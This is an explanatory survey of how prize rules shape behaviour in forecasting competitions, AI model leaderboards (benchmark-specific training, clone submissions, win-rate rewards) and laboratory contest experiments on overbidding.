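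A single prize can also go to a less accurate forecaster when everyone reports honestly. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez et al., 2021) gives an example in which an event has a true probability of 50%. Alice reports 50%, Bob 90% and Charlie 10%. Bob scores best if the event happens and Charlie scores best if it doesn't, so Alice can't win even though her forecast is exactly right. If she reports 0% or 100% instead, her chance of winning rises to 50%.

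Real competitors make such calculations. In 2017, Andrew Landgraf won a college basketball forecasting competition on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning contests. He modeled his rivals' likely entries as well as the games, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five, according to *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021).

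### Whether more questions restore honesty

Luck matters less in a longer competition. In an example in *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025), a forecaster whose probabilities are 10% off has a 16% chance of beating one who knows the true probabilities over 100 questions, but a 2% chance over 400. Organizers often assume that these problems disappear when there are many questions.

However, the incentives depend on the standings as well as the number of questions. Near the end of a competition, forecasters in second or third place can gain by gambling on their last few forecasts, while the leader can protect a lead by copying the others' forecasts.

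*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) showed that even a forecaster who answers every question at the start can have a reason to hedge. In the paper's model, one forecaster knows the true probabilities, and the others, who know nothing, always report 50%. If the favorite in each of 32 games has a 90% chance of winning, the informed forecaster does better by reporting 70%, halfway between the truth and the rivals' forecasts.

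A rival who always reports 50% loses 0.25 per game. The informed forecaster, who honestly reports 90% for each favorite, loses 0.01 when a favorite wins and 0.81 when one is beaten, and so beats the rival if fewer than 30% of favorites are beaten. Reporting 70% instead changes these losses to 0.09 and 0.49, and the forecaster then beats the rival if fewer than 40% of favorites are beaten. Hedging this way raises the expected loss per game from 0.09 to 0.13 but lets the forecaster stay ahead through more upsets.

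Hedging helps very little in this example. Against one such rival, the honest forecaster would lose about one competition in 1,200, and the hedging forecaster about one in 180,000. The result disproves the claim that honesty is always the best strategy when there are many questions, but an expert with such a large lead has little practical reason to hedge.

Monroe and colleagues also found that two forecasters stay roughly honest if both believe they can win and are unsure enough about each other's reports and the outcomes. Adding questions can make the first condition harder to meet, because the better forecaster pulls ahead.

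### Lotteries that keep forecasts honest

Witkowski and colleagues show that dividing the prize in proportion to the quadratic scores, or using those shares as chances of winning, also distorts forecasts. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 50% chance and knows that the only rival will report 100%. An honest report earns an expected share of 71%, but a report of 80% earns 74%. If the event doesn't happen, the rival scores zero and the forecaster gets the whole prize with either report. If it does happen, the 80% report earns a larger share.

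Their solution is to compare scores by subtraction. With n forecasters, the organizer draws the winner at random, and forecaster i has a chance of

1/n + (1/n) × (i's score − average score of the others).

Here the score is 1 minus the quadratic loss, so it lies between 0 and 1. The chances of winning are never negative and always add up to 1. Forecasters can't change each other's scores, so they can improve their chances only by raising their own expected scores, which requires honest forecasts. The subtraction comes from *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (Kilgour and Gerchak, 2004), which used it to set payments instead of chances.

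In the example with eleven forecasters who all believe an event has a 60% chance of happening, each would still have a 9.1% chance of winning if they all reported honestly. If one of them reported 100% instead, that forecaster's expected score would be 0.60, compared with 0.76 for the others, and their chance of winning would fall to 7.6%.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that without a random draw, no rule for choosing the winner can make an honest report strictly better than every other report. A forecaster can choose from infinitely many probabilities, but there are only finitely many sets of outcomes in which a report can win. Some different reports must therefore win in exactly the same cases, and a forecaster who believes one of them is just as likely to win by reporting another.

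However, this lottery is poor at finding the best forecaster. With n forecasters, nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, so even a perfect forecaster in a field of 100 wins at most 2% of the time. Witkowski and colleagues therefore propose holding a separate lottery for each event and giving the prize to whoever wins the most. As the number of events grows, the best forecaster becomes almost certain to win. Honesty remains the best strategy if forecasters believe the events are independent, so that the result of one wouldn't change their view of another.

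### How many events are enough

A perfect forecaster among 100 still wins at most 2% of the individual lotteries, compared with about 1% for everyone else. It takes many events for this advantage to outweigh luck. Frongillo and colleagues improved the original estimate of how many events are enough, and then proposed a method that needs fewer. It chooses forecaster i with probability

exp(η × i's total score) / (sum of exp(η × total score) over all forecasters).

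This formula, called Multiplicative Weights, has the same form as the Bradley-Terry model. The number η sets how strongly the chance of winning responds to the score. When η is small, one answer hardly changes the odds, so a forecaster gains almost nothing by exaggerating it. A forecaster who cares only about winning will report a probability within 4η of their true belief. With η = 0.0025, the difference is at most one percentage point.

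The table applies the paper's formulas to a competition where the organizer wants a 95% chance of choosing a forecaster whose accuracy is within 0.1 of the best. Accuracy is 1 minus the average squared difference between the forecaster's probabilities and the true probabilities.

| Method | Events for 100 forecasters | Events for 1,000 forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Best total score, if everyone is honest | 1,520 | 1,981 |
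| One lottery per event, original estimate | 17.6 million | 2.3 billion |
| One lottery per event, improved estimate | 444,000 | 5.6 million |
| Multiplicative Weights | 166,000 | 212,000 |

These numbers are enough even in the worst case, and fewer events may be enough in practice. But the target is loose, since a forecaster who is 30 percentage points off on every question would still score within 0.1 of a perfect one. The 2017 Kaggle competition had 442 entrants and the equivalent of 2,278 yes-or-no events, far too few for either honest method to guarantee meeting that target.

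The number of events Multiplicative Weights needs grows with the logarithm of the number of forecasters, just as it would if everyone were honest. But in the table, dealing with strategic forecasters still multiplies the number of events by more than 100.

Events that move together provide less information about who forecasts best. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of many events that share one probability, which is equally likely to be 25% or 75%. Until that probability is known, the correct forecast for each event is 50%. But if one rival reports 25% throughout and another reports 75%, one of them will look better than the forecaster who is right. The paper proves that Multiplicative Weights still works if only small groups of events are strongly linked, but the number of events guaranteed to be enough rises with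 the square of the group size, so it is a hundred times larger for groups of ten. No number is enough if all the events always have the same outcome.

Some organizers choose a forecaster repeatedly, for example to decide whose advice to follow each day. A forecaster might then answer dishonestly today to improve its chance of being chosen later. Frongillo and colleagues showed that the Multiplicative Weights algorithm keeps such forecasters approximately honest. *No-regret incentive-compatible online learning under exact truthfulness with non-myopic experts* (2025) extends the lottery for each event to this setting, making exact honesty the best strategy even for forecasters who plan ahead. Over many rounds, the organizer's average score is also at least about as good as the best single forecaster's.

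## Mathematical models of competition on AI leaderboards

Organizers of AI leaderboards usually don't control the reward for a rank, unlike organizers of forecasting competitions, who control the prize and so can use a lottery to keep forecasters honest. Most mathematical models of leaderboards therefore take that reward as given, and researchers use them to study what organizers can achieve by changing how they test and rank AI models.

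### Rewards that come in steps

*Utility is in the Eye of the User* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2020) made an early version of the argument, before the first chatbots based on large language models became popular. A developer moves up a leaderboard only by passing another model, so the developer's reward rises in steps, but users benefit from any improvement, however small.

In their example, a simple model answers 78% of a benchmark's questions correctly, a somewhat better one answers 81%, and the best and largest answers 92%. A new model would enter in second place whether it scored 82% or 91%, although it would be far more useful at 91%. A small model that scored 85% might suit someone who can't afford to run the largest one, but its developer couldn't reach first place with it. On one leaderboard of the time, most entries were indeed large models that scored above 85%.

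Ethayarajh and Jurafsky thought that developers responded to users' demand for efficient models as well as to rank. For example, DistilBERT was 40% smaller than BERT and kept 97% of its language understanding. They proposed that leaderboards publish each model's size, speed and energy use, so that users could rank the models by their own priorities. A model would still move up each user's ranking in steps, but the improvement needed to move up would differ from user to user.

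### When a leaderboard never settles

Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, turned this competition into a game. Each model has a latent quality, meaning its general ability, which the benchmark is supposed to measure. Its developer can also pay for benchmark-specific training, which raises the score without a matching gain in general ability. The organizer first announces how it will test the models. The developers, who know the latent quality of every model, then choose their amounts of benchmark-specific training at the same time. Each developer's payoff is

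reward for its model's rank − cost of its benchmark-specific training.

The paper makes three assumptions about scores. First, a better model scores higher after the same amount of this training. Second, each additional step of training raises the score by no more than the one before, and the score eventually levels off. Third, the extra training that a weaker model needs to match a better one doesn't shrink as the target score rises. The paper also assumes that each additional step costs at least as much as the one before.

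Chen and colleagues prove that if developers have settled on fixed amounts of training and none of them wants to change, the leaderboard must rank their models in order of latent quality. A better model needs less training to reach any given score, so if a higher rank were worth the extra training to a weaker model's developer, it would also be worth it to the better model's developer.

The developer of the last-place model gets the same reward with or without benchmark-specific training, so it does none. The developer of the next model up can then stay ahead without any, so it does none either, and the same reasoning applies all the way up the leaderboard. Therefore, if an equilibrium exists, no developer does any benchmark-specific training in it.

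That outcome is an equilibrium only if, for every model below first place,

cost of overtaking the next model ≥ reward for the next rank − reward for the current rank.

If the condition fails for even one model, its developer will start training for the benchmark, and there is no equilibrium.

Suppose four developers compete, and overtaking the next model always costs 15. The table compares two ways of dividing rewards worth 100 in total.

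| Rank | Winner-take-all reward | Gain from moving up one rank | Graduated reward | Gain from moving up one rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | – | 40 | – |
| 2 | 0 | 100 | 30 | 10 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Under winner-take-all, the developer in second place can gain 100 by spending 15 on training to overtake the leader. The former leader can then retake first place with a little extra training, which wastes the challenger's 15. The challenger either spends more or gives up. If it gives up, the leader no longer needs its extra training and stops paying for it, so the challenger can overtake for 15 again.

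With graduated rewards, no developer would pay 15 to move up one rank and gain 10. Moving up two ranks doesn't help either, because under the paper's assumptions it costs at least 30 and gains only 20. The leaderboard is stable and ranks the models by latent quality.

Top-k rules, which reward the first k ranks equally, move the strongest incentive to overtake to the cutoff. If the first two ranks each receive 50 and the third receives nothing, the developer in third place can gain 50 by moving up one rank. Graduated rewards can also become unstable if the leaderboard grows important enough. Doubling rewards of 40, 30, 20 and 10 raises the gap between ranks from 10 to 20, which is more than the 15 needed to overtake. Stability is also less likely when models have similar scores, because overtaking then takes less effort. This happens on old benchmarks that every leading model has nearly mastered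 and on new ones where all models score poorly.

One passage in the paper links the instability to rewards that are "sufficiently flat", but under the theorem the instability comes from large gaps between adjacent ranks. The theorem also covers only pure strategies, in which each developer chooses a fixed amount of training. It leaves open whether developers could reach an equilibrium by choosing how much to train at random, as contestants do with their bids in an all-pay auction.

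The model leaves out noise in the scores, which would make overtaking uncertain. With enough noise, as in Lazear and Rosen's tournament, there can be an equilibrium where every developer chooses a fixed, positive amount of effort. Chen and colleagues leave noise and uncertainty about competitors to later work.

A more serious limitation is that latent quality never changes in this model. All effort is therefore wasteful, and the best outcome is for no developer to make any. Paying every developer 25 would make the leaderboard perfectly stable but remove any reward for building a better model. The theorem shows how to discourage benchmark-specific training, and a sponsor would have to weigh that against the incentives for real improvement that larger gaps between rewards provide.

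### Tuning every model before the test

An organizer that can't change the rewards may be able to make it harder for one model to overtake another. Chen and colleagues study a method called tune-before-test, in which the evaluator gives every model the same amount of benchmark-specific training before testing it. Because this training has diminishing returns, any extra training a developer does beforehand in private raises the score only slightly, so overtaking another model takes much more of it.

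One experiment used five sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of language models from Alibaba, and Winogrande, a benchmark that tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to. Each model was trained for up to 3,000 steps, with eight examples per step, and a curve was fitted to its accuracy. Based on these curves, the smallest number of extra steps that would let any model overtake the next larger one was 18 without common tuning and 384,668 after 3,000 steps of common tuning.

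In terms of the earlier example, if 18 steps cost 15, then 384,668 steps would cost about 320,000 at the same rate, far more than even a winner-take-all reward of 100. Much less tuning might be enough, since Chen and colleagues estimate that about four common steps would deter a developer for whom moving up one rank was worth 1,000 steps of training. Their formula leaves out a constant factor, so this estimate is rough at best.

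The evidence for the larger number, 384,668 steps, is also weak. It is about 128 times the length of the longest training runs behind the curves, which lasted 3,000 steps. All five models belong to the Qwen family, and the test uses a model's size in place of its latent quality. Rival models from different companies may be much closer in quality than a small and a large Qwen model. The researchers repeated the training on eight other benchmarks and found that their assumptions largely held, with a few anomalies. On HellaSwag, one of the eight, no amount of extra training let a smaller model catch up with a larger one, so the smaller model's developer would have had no incentive to train it further.

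Tune-before-test takes computing time, and the evaluator must train every model, which is difficult when a company keeps its model's weights secret. It may also favor models that learn quickly from examples over models that were already good at the task. Many benchmarks also lack training data. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) presents a version that needs only one example from the benchmark, followed by reinforcement learning on the remaining questions. This version made model rankings more consistent between two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA.

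### Why removing rivals isn't enough

Replacing competition for rank with absolute scoring may not remove the incentive to neglect whatever a benchmark leaves out. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a developer that has this incentive even though it has no rivals and its reward is its own published score.

Suppose users need help equally often with mathematics, coding and translation, but the evaluator publishes tests only for mathematics and coding. Improving a model's translation then earns its developer nothing. Truong and colleagues prove that if an evaluator knows only some of the tasks that matter, no fixed, published set of tests can guarantee that users get the best model.

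One proposed remedy is to keep the choice of test secret. The evaluator draws one task at random from those it has and pays the developer according to the score on that task. A developer that thinks mathematics, coding and translation are equally likely to come up will work on all three. This can work even if the evaluator has no translation test, as long as the developer believes that it might have one. The method depends on beliefs that are hard to measure, and it helps most when developers know more about users' needs than the evaluator does.

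Secrecy wears off if the evaluator publishes the tasks it used after each round, because the developer gradually learns what the evaluator tends to test. In the model, the upper limit on the harm from this, as a share of its maximum, is

tasks revealed so far / (tasks revealed so far + all tasks that matter).

With 400 tasks that matter and four revealed per round, the limit is 9% of its maximum after ten rounds and 50% after 100 rounds. Revealing fewer tasks per round slows the leak but makes scores noisier. A score based on one task has about four times the standard deviation of a score based on sixteen.

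An evaluator can counteract the leak by finding out what its tests are missing, for example from users' complaints, and adding tasks to cover it. Truong and colleagues simulated this with data from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The evaluator initially knew of 90 of the 400 tasks, and those 90 covered only four of the eight underlying skills. The harm grew throughout the simulation when the evaluator never corrected its selection, but rose and then declined when it made regular corrections. The worst results came from revealing many tasks and rarely updating them, which Truong and colleagues describe as the default for many benchmarks.

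*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a simulated market. Customers choose a provider partly by its published benchmark scores, but their satisfaction depends on what its model can do. Scores drift away from satisfaction when the benchmark weights abilities differently than customers do and providers discover that investing in the benchmark raises scores faster than investing in what customers need. Neither condition requires a prize for first place, although such a prize could strengthen the incentive to invest in the benchmark.

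### How clones exploit noisy votes

When scores are exact, copying a losing model under winner-take-all doesn't help, because the copy also loses. But Arena's ratings depend on a limited number of votes, so identical models can receive different ratings by luck. Hays and colleagues show that a developer can exploit this by entering clones, which are identical or nearly identical copies of a model.

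In a mathematical model where only first place on a leaderboard is rewarded, a developer can benefit from submitting several copies of the same AI model. Each copy collects its own votes, so it has a separate chance of getting a high rating by luck. Low ratings for the other copies don't reduce the developer's reward.

Suppose ten developers each enter one model and all ten are equally good. Each has a 10% chance of finishing first. If one developer enters k copies and the others still enter one model each, that developer's chance becomes

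k / (k + 9).

Entering a second copy of a model raises its developer's chance of winning from 10% to 18%. Ten copies raise it to 53% and lower each honest rival's chance from 10% to about 5%, even though the model is no better.

A clone is also a new competitor, so it slightly changes every model's rating and could hurt the developer that entered it. Hays and colleagues prove that this effect becomes small when there are many models and many votes on each pair. A developer then benefits from entering another copy as long as the model has a realistic chance of winning a leaderboard the developer cares about and the developer isn't already certain to win it. The proof assumes that all voters follow the Bradley-Terry formula, so the problem can arise even without careless voters or a faulty rating method.

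To estimate the size of the effect, they treated Arena's ratings from January 1, 2026 as the models' true quality and simulated new votes with one to five clones of each model. Some models gained seven or more places from a single clone. The gains were largest on the boards for coding, expert questions and longer conversations, which had fewer than 30 votes per pair of models. They were much smaller on the main text board, where there were more votes.

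The best and worst models gained almost nothing. Models gained most where many others had nearly the same rating, because a little luck moved them past several rivals. A gain of seven places in the middle of the table is worth little if only first place is rewarded. It could matter if lower-ranked models also attract customers, or if the model could compete for first place on a smaller leaderboard.

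Proportional prizes wouldn't remove the incentive, since they reward copies even when scores are exact.

### Letting developers rank their own models

The obvious defense is to ban clones, but an arena can't easily recognize them. Companies keep their models' weights secret, and a small change would make a copy look like a new model. Hays and colleagues propose a rule called You-Rank-We-Rank that works without identifying clones. Each developer ranks its own models in advance. After the votes come in, the arena lowers any model's rating that is higher than the rating of a model its developer placed above it. In other words,

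corrected rating = the lowest of the model's own rating and the ratings of all models its developer placed above it.

For example, a developer enters two copies of a model, A and B, and puts A first. If A receives a rating of 1,490 and B receives 1,512, the arena lowers B to 1,490. If A receives 1,512 and B receives 1,490, both keep their ratings. Either way, the developer's best result is A's rating. Entering B brings almost no benefit because the developer doesn't know in advance which copy will be lucky.

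In the simulations, the average gain from cloning under this rule was close to zero. A few models still gained up to about two places, because a clone changes the other models' ratings. When developers ranked their own models correctly, the rule also made the overall ranking more accurate, often reducing its distance from the true order by dozens of swaps between neighboring models. On most boards, it still helped when developers made mistakes, until their rankings contained roughly as many errors as there were models.

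However, developers may have a reason to rank their models dishonestly. Suppose a company has a closed model that is slightly better than its open one. Neither can win the overall leaderboard, but the open model could win the leaderboard for open models. If the company honestly ranks the closed model first and that model gets a low rating by chance, the arena lowers the open model's rating too. The company can avoid this risk by ranking the open model first.

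Hays and colleagues suggest correcting the ratings separately for each board. A closed model then can't affect the board for open models, and honest ranking is the best strategy for a developer that enters each model once. But two models may appear in opposite orders on different boards. A different version ignores the developer's ranking when the votes clearly separate two models, which limits the damage from mistakes and dishonesty.

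The rule has a bigger weakness on a leaderboard like Arena, which accepts new models all the time. A developer could enter one copy, wait for its rating, then enter another and rank it above the first. If the developer repeated this until a copy got a high rating by chance, it would recover most of the advantage of cloning. The proofs don't cover this case because they assume that developers submit all their models and rankings before voting begins.

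### Paying by the share of choices

A developer could also be rewarded for how often users choose its model, which is closer to a proportional prize than to winner-take-all. Donahue and Raghavan (2026) show in *Impacts of Aggregation on Model Diversity and Consumer Utility* that this rule can push developers to make similar models when users would be better off with different ones.

In their model, users have several kinds of tasks and choose an AI model separately for each. If a model's answer to a task has value v, the probability that a user chooses it is

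exp(v/β) / (sum of exp(v/β) over all models).

This formula extends the Bradley-Terry formula to any number of models. The number β measures how randomly users choose. They nearly always pick the best answer when β is close to zero, and pick almost at random when it is very large.

Suppose there are two tasks, β is 1, and the only existing model gives answers worth 5 on each. A new developer has 12 points of value to divide between the tasks. It can make its model's answers worth 6 on each task or put all 12 points into one.

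| New model's answers | Average win rate | Average value to users | Average of win rate × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 6 | 73% | 5.7 | 4.4 |
| 12 and 0 | 50% | 8.5 | 6.0 |

A developer rewarded by win rate divides its points evenly between the two tasks, because a narrow win counts as much as an overwhelming one. The market then has two models with the same strengths, one slightly better than the other. Users would gain much more from a specialist, which they could use for one task while keeping the old model for the other.

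The result depends on the new developer being strong enough to compete on every task. If it has only 8 points, dividing them evenly gives it a win rate of 27%, while specializing gives it 48%, so win rate already encourages specialization. Donahue and Raghavan prove that a sufficiently strong newcomer will instead aim for the same win rate on every task.

Developers that improve existing models face a similar pressure. If a model wins a share p of the choices on a task, a small improvement raises its win rate in proportion to p(1 − p). With two models, p(1 − p) is the same for both, so both developers want to improve on the same task. Suppose model A wins 50% of the time on writing and 90% on coding. Then p(1 − p) is 0.25 for writing and 0.09 for coding, so both developers work on writing. Users would gain about 60% more from small improvements of equal size if A's developer worked on coding,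 where A is already ahead, and B's worked on writing.

In this framework, improving a model can make users worse off. If model A's answers are worth 5 and model B's are worth 1, users choose B only about 2% of the time, and the average value they receive is 4.9. If the value of B's answers rises to 4, users choose B 27% of the time, and the average falls to 4.7. The average falls because B now attracts more users who would have received a better answer from A.

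Donahue and Raghavan propose paying developers by weighted win rate, which multiplies the win rate by the value of the model's answers. An arena could measure it by asking users to choose the answer they prefer and rate it. This makes specialization more profitable, as the last column of the table shows. They prove that if a newcomer is strong enough to equalize its win rates, switching to weighted win rate always makes users better off.

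The guarantee is weaker for developers that improve existing models. Weighted win rate leads two developers to work on different tasks only if their strengths already differ enough. It can also produce a worse result than ordinary win rate, but only when one developer is so far behind that users would be better off if that developer didn't improve its model on either task.

Donahue and Raghavan tested the idea on scores from MT-Bench-101, a benchmark of 13 conversation tasks with a maximum score of 10. They added a hypothetical new model to a market of the three weakest models and distributed 120 points across its task scores. The distribution that maximized its win rate was fairly even, with scores from about 6 to 10. The one that maximized its weighted win rate had scores of 10 on twelve tasks and 0 on the other, and it gave users a larger total benefit. They chose the 120 points to illustrate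 the theory, and they excluded GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 because those models were better than the others at almost everything. The test shows that the effect can occur with realistic scores, but not how common it is.

A flaw in weighted win rate is that it gives a model the same score of 0 for a worthless answer as for declining the task. Declining would be better, because some users will choose the worthless answer by mistake. The method also needs users to rate answers, which Chatbot Arena deliberately avoids. Specialist models help only people who are willing to switch between models or who use a program that chooses for them.

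The benefits of specialization also depend on how abilities are related. In Donahue and Raghavan's model, a developer can move value freely from one task to another. Chen and colleagues assign each AI model a single latent quality and cite evidence that one general factor explains much of the difference between models across benchmarks. If that is right, a developer can't make a model twice as good at coding by giving up on writing, and weighted win rate would change the developer's choices less than the example suggests.

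## Laboratory experiments on effort and overbidding

The leaderboard models above assume that developers work out which choice benefits them most. Economists have tested this assumption on people, mostly students who compete for small cash prizes in a laboratory. Participants usually spend more than self-interested, risk-neutral players would in equilibrium. Economists call this overbidding.

### Same equilibrium, different effort

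Cason and colleagues tested winner-take-all, lottery and proportional-prize contests on 144 undergraduates at Purdue University. In each round, a computer paired the participants at random and gave each of them 100 "francs", an experimental currency. The two members of each pair then chose efforts between 0 and 100 to compete for another 100 francs. As in the model described earlier, the cost of an effort was its square divided by 100, and a random factor multiplied the effort.

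Every participant played 20 rounds of each contest, and the order varied between sessions. After each round, they saw both efforts, both random factors and their own earnings. Half of the sessions used a noisier random factor. The table compares the results with the equilibrium.

| Contest | Noise | Predicted effort | Observed effort | Predicted profit | Observed profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
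| Winner-take-all | Less | 70.7 | 62.4 | 0 | 6.7 |
| Winner-take-all | More | 50.0 | 51.2 | 25.0 | 20.8 |
| Lottery | Less | 34.6 | 51.3 | 38.0 | 19.7 |
| Lottery | More | 31.1 | 46.1 | 40.3 | 25.8 |
| Proportional prize | Less | 34.6 | 45.2 | 38.0 | 27.1 |
| Proportional prize | More | 31.1 | 42.4 | 40.3 | 28.9 |

The winner-take-all contest produced the most effort, as predicted. The lottery and proportional-prize contests have the same equilibrium effort, but participants exceeded it by 48% in the lottery and by 31% to 36% in the proportional-prize contest.

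This extra effort reduced participants' profits. Two contestants always divide 100 francs, so the average prize is 50 and average profit depends only on what they spend. With less noise, the equilibrium cost of effort is 12 francs, but participants spent an average of 30 in the lottery and 23 in the proportional-prize contest. Effort differed between these two contests by a statistically significant amount at both noise levels, but profit did so only with less noise.

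Participants may also have favored the middle of the range. Predicted effort runs from 31 to 71, while average observed effort runs only from 42 to 62. Cason and colleagues suggest that this may be why winner-take-all effort fell short of the prediction, and it could also explain some of the overbidding in the other two contests. A preference for the middle can't explain why the lottery drew more effort than the proportional prize, since both had the same range and the same equilibrium.

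Other experiments support that difference less consistently. In *Overbidding and overspreading in rent-seeking experiments* (Chowdhury, Sheremeta and Turocy, 2014), groups of four competed for a prize of 80, with an equilibrium effort of 15 in every version. When each unit of effort cost more than the last, average effort was 29.0 in the lottery and 17.7 with a proportional prize. When every unit cost the same, the averages were 26.2 and 23.0, too close to show a clear difference. On average, participants made a profit with a proportional prize and rising costs, but lost money in the other three versions.

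One experiment found the opposite order, with people spending less when competing for a single prize than for a proportional one (Shupp, Sheremeta and colleagues, 2013, *Resource allocation contests*). Participants' measured dislike of losses predicted their behavior in the single-prize contest but not in the proportional one, where losses are unlikely.

### When people can stay out

Participants in these experiments had to compete, but Cason, Masters and Sheremeta (2010), in *Entry into Winner-Take-All and Proportional-Prize Contests*, let people choose whether to. Participants added up sets of five two-digit numbers by hand for five minutes. They could take a piece rate of $0.40 per correct answer or enter a four-person contest with a $20 prize. The contest was winner-take-all in three rounds and proportional-prize in three others.

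The 69 main participants competed against recorded scores from preliminary sessions, in which 24 students had worked under each rule without choosing between them. Before choosing a rule, each participant saw how many problems their three rivals had solved at the piece rate. This let the experimenters control how strong the competition looked.

| Rivals | Entered winner-take-all | Entered proportional prize |
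|---|---|---|
| Weaker group | 91% | 93% |
| Stronger group | 25% | 43% |
| Group with one of the top scorers | 7% | 51% |
| All rounds | 41% | 62% |

When one rival was outstanding, participants stayed out of the winner-take-all contest, but half still entered the contest that shared the prize proportionally. Weaker participants accounted for this difference, since those who were better than their rivals entered both contests about equally often. Entrants solved 1,509 problems under proportional prizes, 40% more than the 1,077 they solved under winner-take-all.

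However, the proportional prize moved work into the contest more than it created new work. People who stayed out kept solving problems at the piece rate, and with their answers included, the totals were 2,580 in the proportional rounds and 2,517 in the winner-take-all rounds. A sponsor who wants more people working on a particular problem would care about the number of answers within the contest, while an employer who benefits from all the work would care about the combined total.

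People also entered too often. Participants could have expected to earn more from the piece rate in 36% of entries, and more from entering in only 8.5% of decisions to stay out.

The 2010 and 2020 experiments seem to favor different rules, but participants could change different things in each. In 2020, everyone had the same ability, nobody could leave, and participants bought effort with money, so a steeper reward could lead them to buy more. In 2010, participants had five minutes to solve problems and no other use for the time. The students who had to compete solved 13.4 problems on average under winner-take-all and 13.6 under a proportional prize. The payment rule hardly affected how hard people worked, so it mattered mainly by affecting who entered.

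Winner-take-all prizes therefore seem better for getting effort from evenly matched contestants who are already committed, while proportional prizes seem better for attracting contestants of unequal ability who have other options, such as the small laboratories a benchmark sponsor may hope to attract. The additional entrants matter less if the sponsor needs only the best entry, because the strongest participants in the experiment entered under both rules. The use of recorded rivals is also a limitation, because weak rivals in a real contest could stay out too, which would change the competition for everyone else.

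### How common overbidding is

*Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta, 2013) reviewed 30 studies of lottery contests between equal contestants. In 28 of them, overbidding, or spending above the equilibrium, was statistically significant. The median overbidding rate was 72%, and the highest was 256%. In the first such experiment, from 1989, pairs competed for $8 and spent an average of $2.24 each, 12% more than the equilibrium of $2. Sheremeta was an author of more than a third of the studies, but the others found the same pattern.

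With four contestants and a prize of 100, overbidding by 72% raises each contestant's spending from 18.75 to about 32, and the four together then spend 129 to win 100. In general, n equal contestants lose money on average once they overbid by more than

1 / (n − 1).

The limit is 100% for two contestants, 33% for four and 12.5% for nine, but actual overbidding rises with the number of contestants. In one experiment that Sheremeta reviewed, it was 30% with two contestants, 61% with four and 230% with nine. The nine contestants together spent nearly three times the value of the prize.

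The two studies without significant overbidding both capped spending below the value of the prize. One was an early version of Shupp and colleagues' experiment. People competed once for a prize of 72 and could spend at most 20. They spent 9.4 on average, less than the equilibrium of 13.5. The cap and the lack of practice may explain why this experiment ranked the contests differently from the others.

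Chowdhury and Marini (2023), in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, reanalyzed the data from the same 30 studies. They estimate that each additional contestant is associated with about 21 percentage points more overbidding. The analysis uses only 39 averages, weights small and large experiments equally, and covers five Western countries.

Overbidding also depends on the type of contest. Sheremeta reports that people also overbid in all-pay auctions, but that average effort in Lazear-Rosen tournaments is usually close to the prediction. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that rising effort costs, which are standard in tournament experiments, may explain why tournaments differ. Their own results support this explanation only for proportional prizes, because rising costs did not reduce overbidding in the lottery.

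### Enjoyment of winning and relative standing

People may enjoy winning for its own sake. If winning is worth an extra w on top of the prize V, the equilibrium effort in a lottery contest becomes

(n − 1)(V + w) / n².

If players value winning itself at w, in addition to the prize V, their effort rises in proportion to V + w. They would therefore have to value winning at 72 to overbid by 72% in a contest for a prize of 100.

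Cason and colleagues measured this motive in their 2020 experiment by holding a winner-take-all contest with a prize of zero. Effort still cost money, so anyone who cared only about money should have chosen none, but 58% chose some. Fifteen of the 144 participants chose more than 60, and the same people put in about nine points more than the others in each contest for money.

The other 42% spent nothing on the worthless prize, but they still overbid in the lottery by about 12 points, compared with 16 for all participants. Enjoyment of winning, measured this way, accounts for only about a quarter of the overbidding. It may account for a larger share of the difference between the two contests. All participants together put an average of about five points more effort into the lottery than into the proportional-prize contest, while those who spent nothing on the worthless prize put in only about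 two points more. These comparisons of averages are rough, but they fit the idea that people get less enjoyment from winning when the prize is shared, because there is no clear winner.

The measure has problems. Sheremeta points out that some participants may bid for a prize of zero because they think the experimenter expects it. Others may be confused and would probably overbid in the paid contests too.

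People may also overbid because they want to finish ahead of their rivals. Spending more raises a person's chance of winning and lowers their rivals' expected earnings, so someone who cares about the difference in earnings has a reason to overbid. The evidence is mixed. In one study that Sheremeta reviewed, 67% of participants behaved as if they were seeking status, and another found that spiteful people competed harder. Cason and colleagues asked participants to choose between ways of dividing money with a stranger and found no link between these choices and effort. In one choice, 85% preferred $3 for themselves and $5 for the stranger over $2 each, so most were willing to earn less than the stranger if they earned more themselves.

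Attitudes to risk don't explain overbidding either. Most participants in the 2020 experiment were risk-averse, and the risk-averse ones put in about six points less effort in the lottery. Risk aversion should therefore have made effort lower in the lottery than in the less risky proportional-prize contest.

### Misjudged probabilities and mistakes

People tend to overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. Under a standard formula with its usual setting, people treat a 5% chance as if it were 13% and a 50% chance as if it were 42%. Sheremeta applies this to a lottery contest with a prize of 100. Predicted effort rises slightly with 15 contestants, from about 6 to 7, but falls from 25 to 13 with two, because people undervalue a fair chance of winning.

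Misjudged probabilities may help explain why overbidding grows with the number of contestants, but they can't be its main cause, because experiments with two contestants nearly always find it too. They also can't explain why participants in Chowdhury and colleagues' experiment overbid by 53% for a proportional prize with constant costs, because chance didn't affect the payment.

Mistakes explain more of the evidence. A common model, called quantal response equilibrium, assumes that people choose better options more often than worse ones but don't always choose the best. In most contests, the Nash equilibrium bid is near the bottom of the range of possible bids. This leaves more room for error above it than below, so random mistakes raise the average bid.

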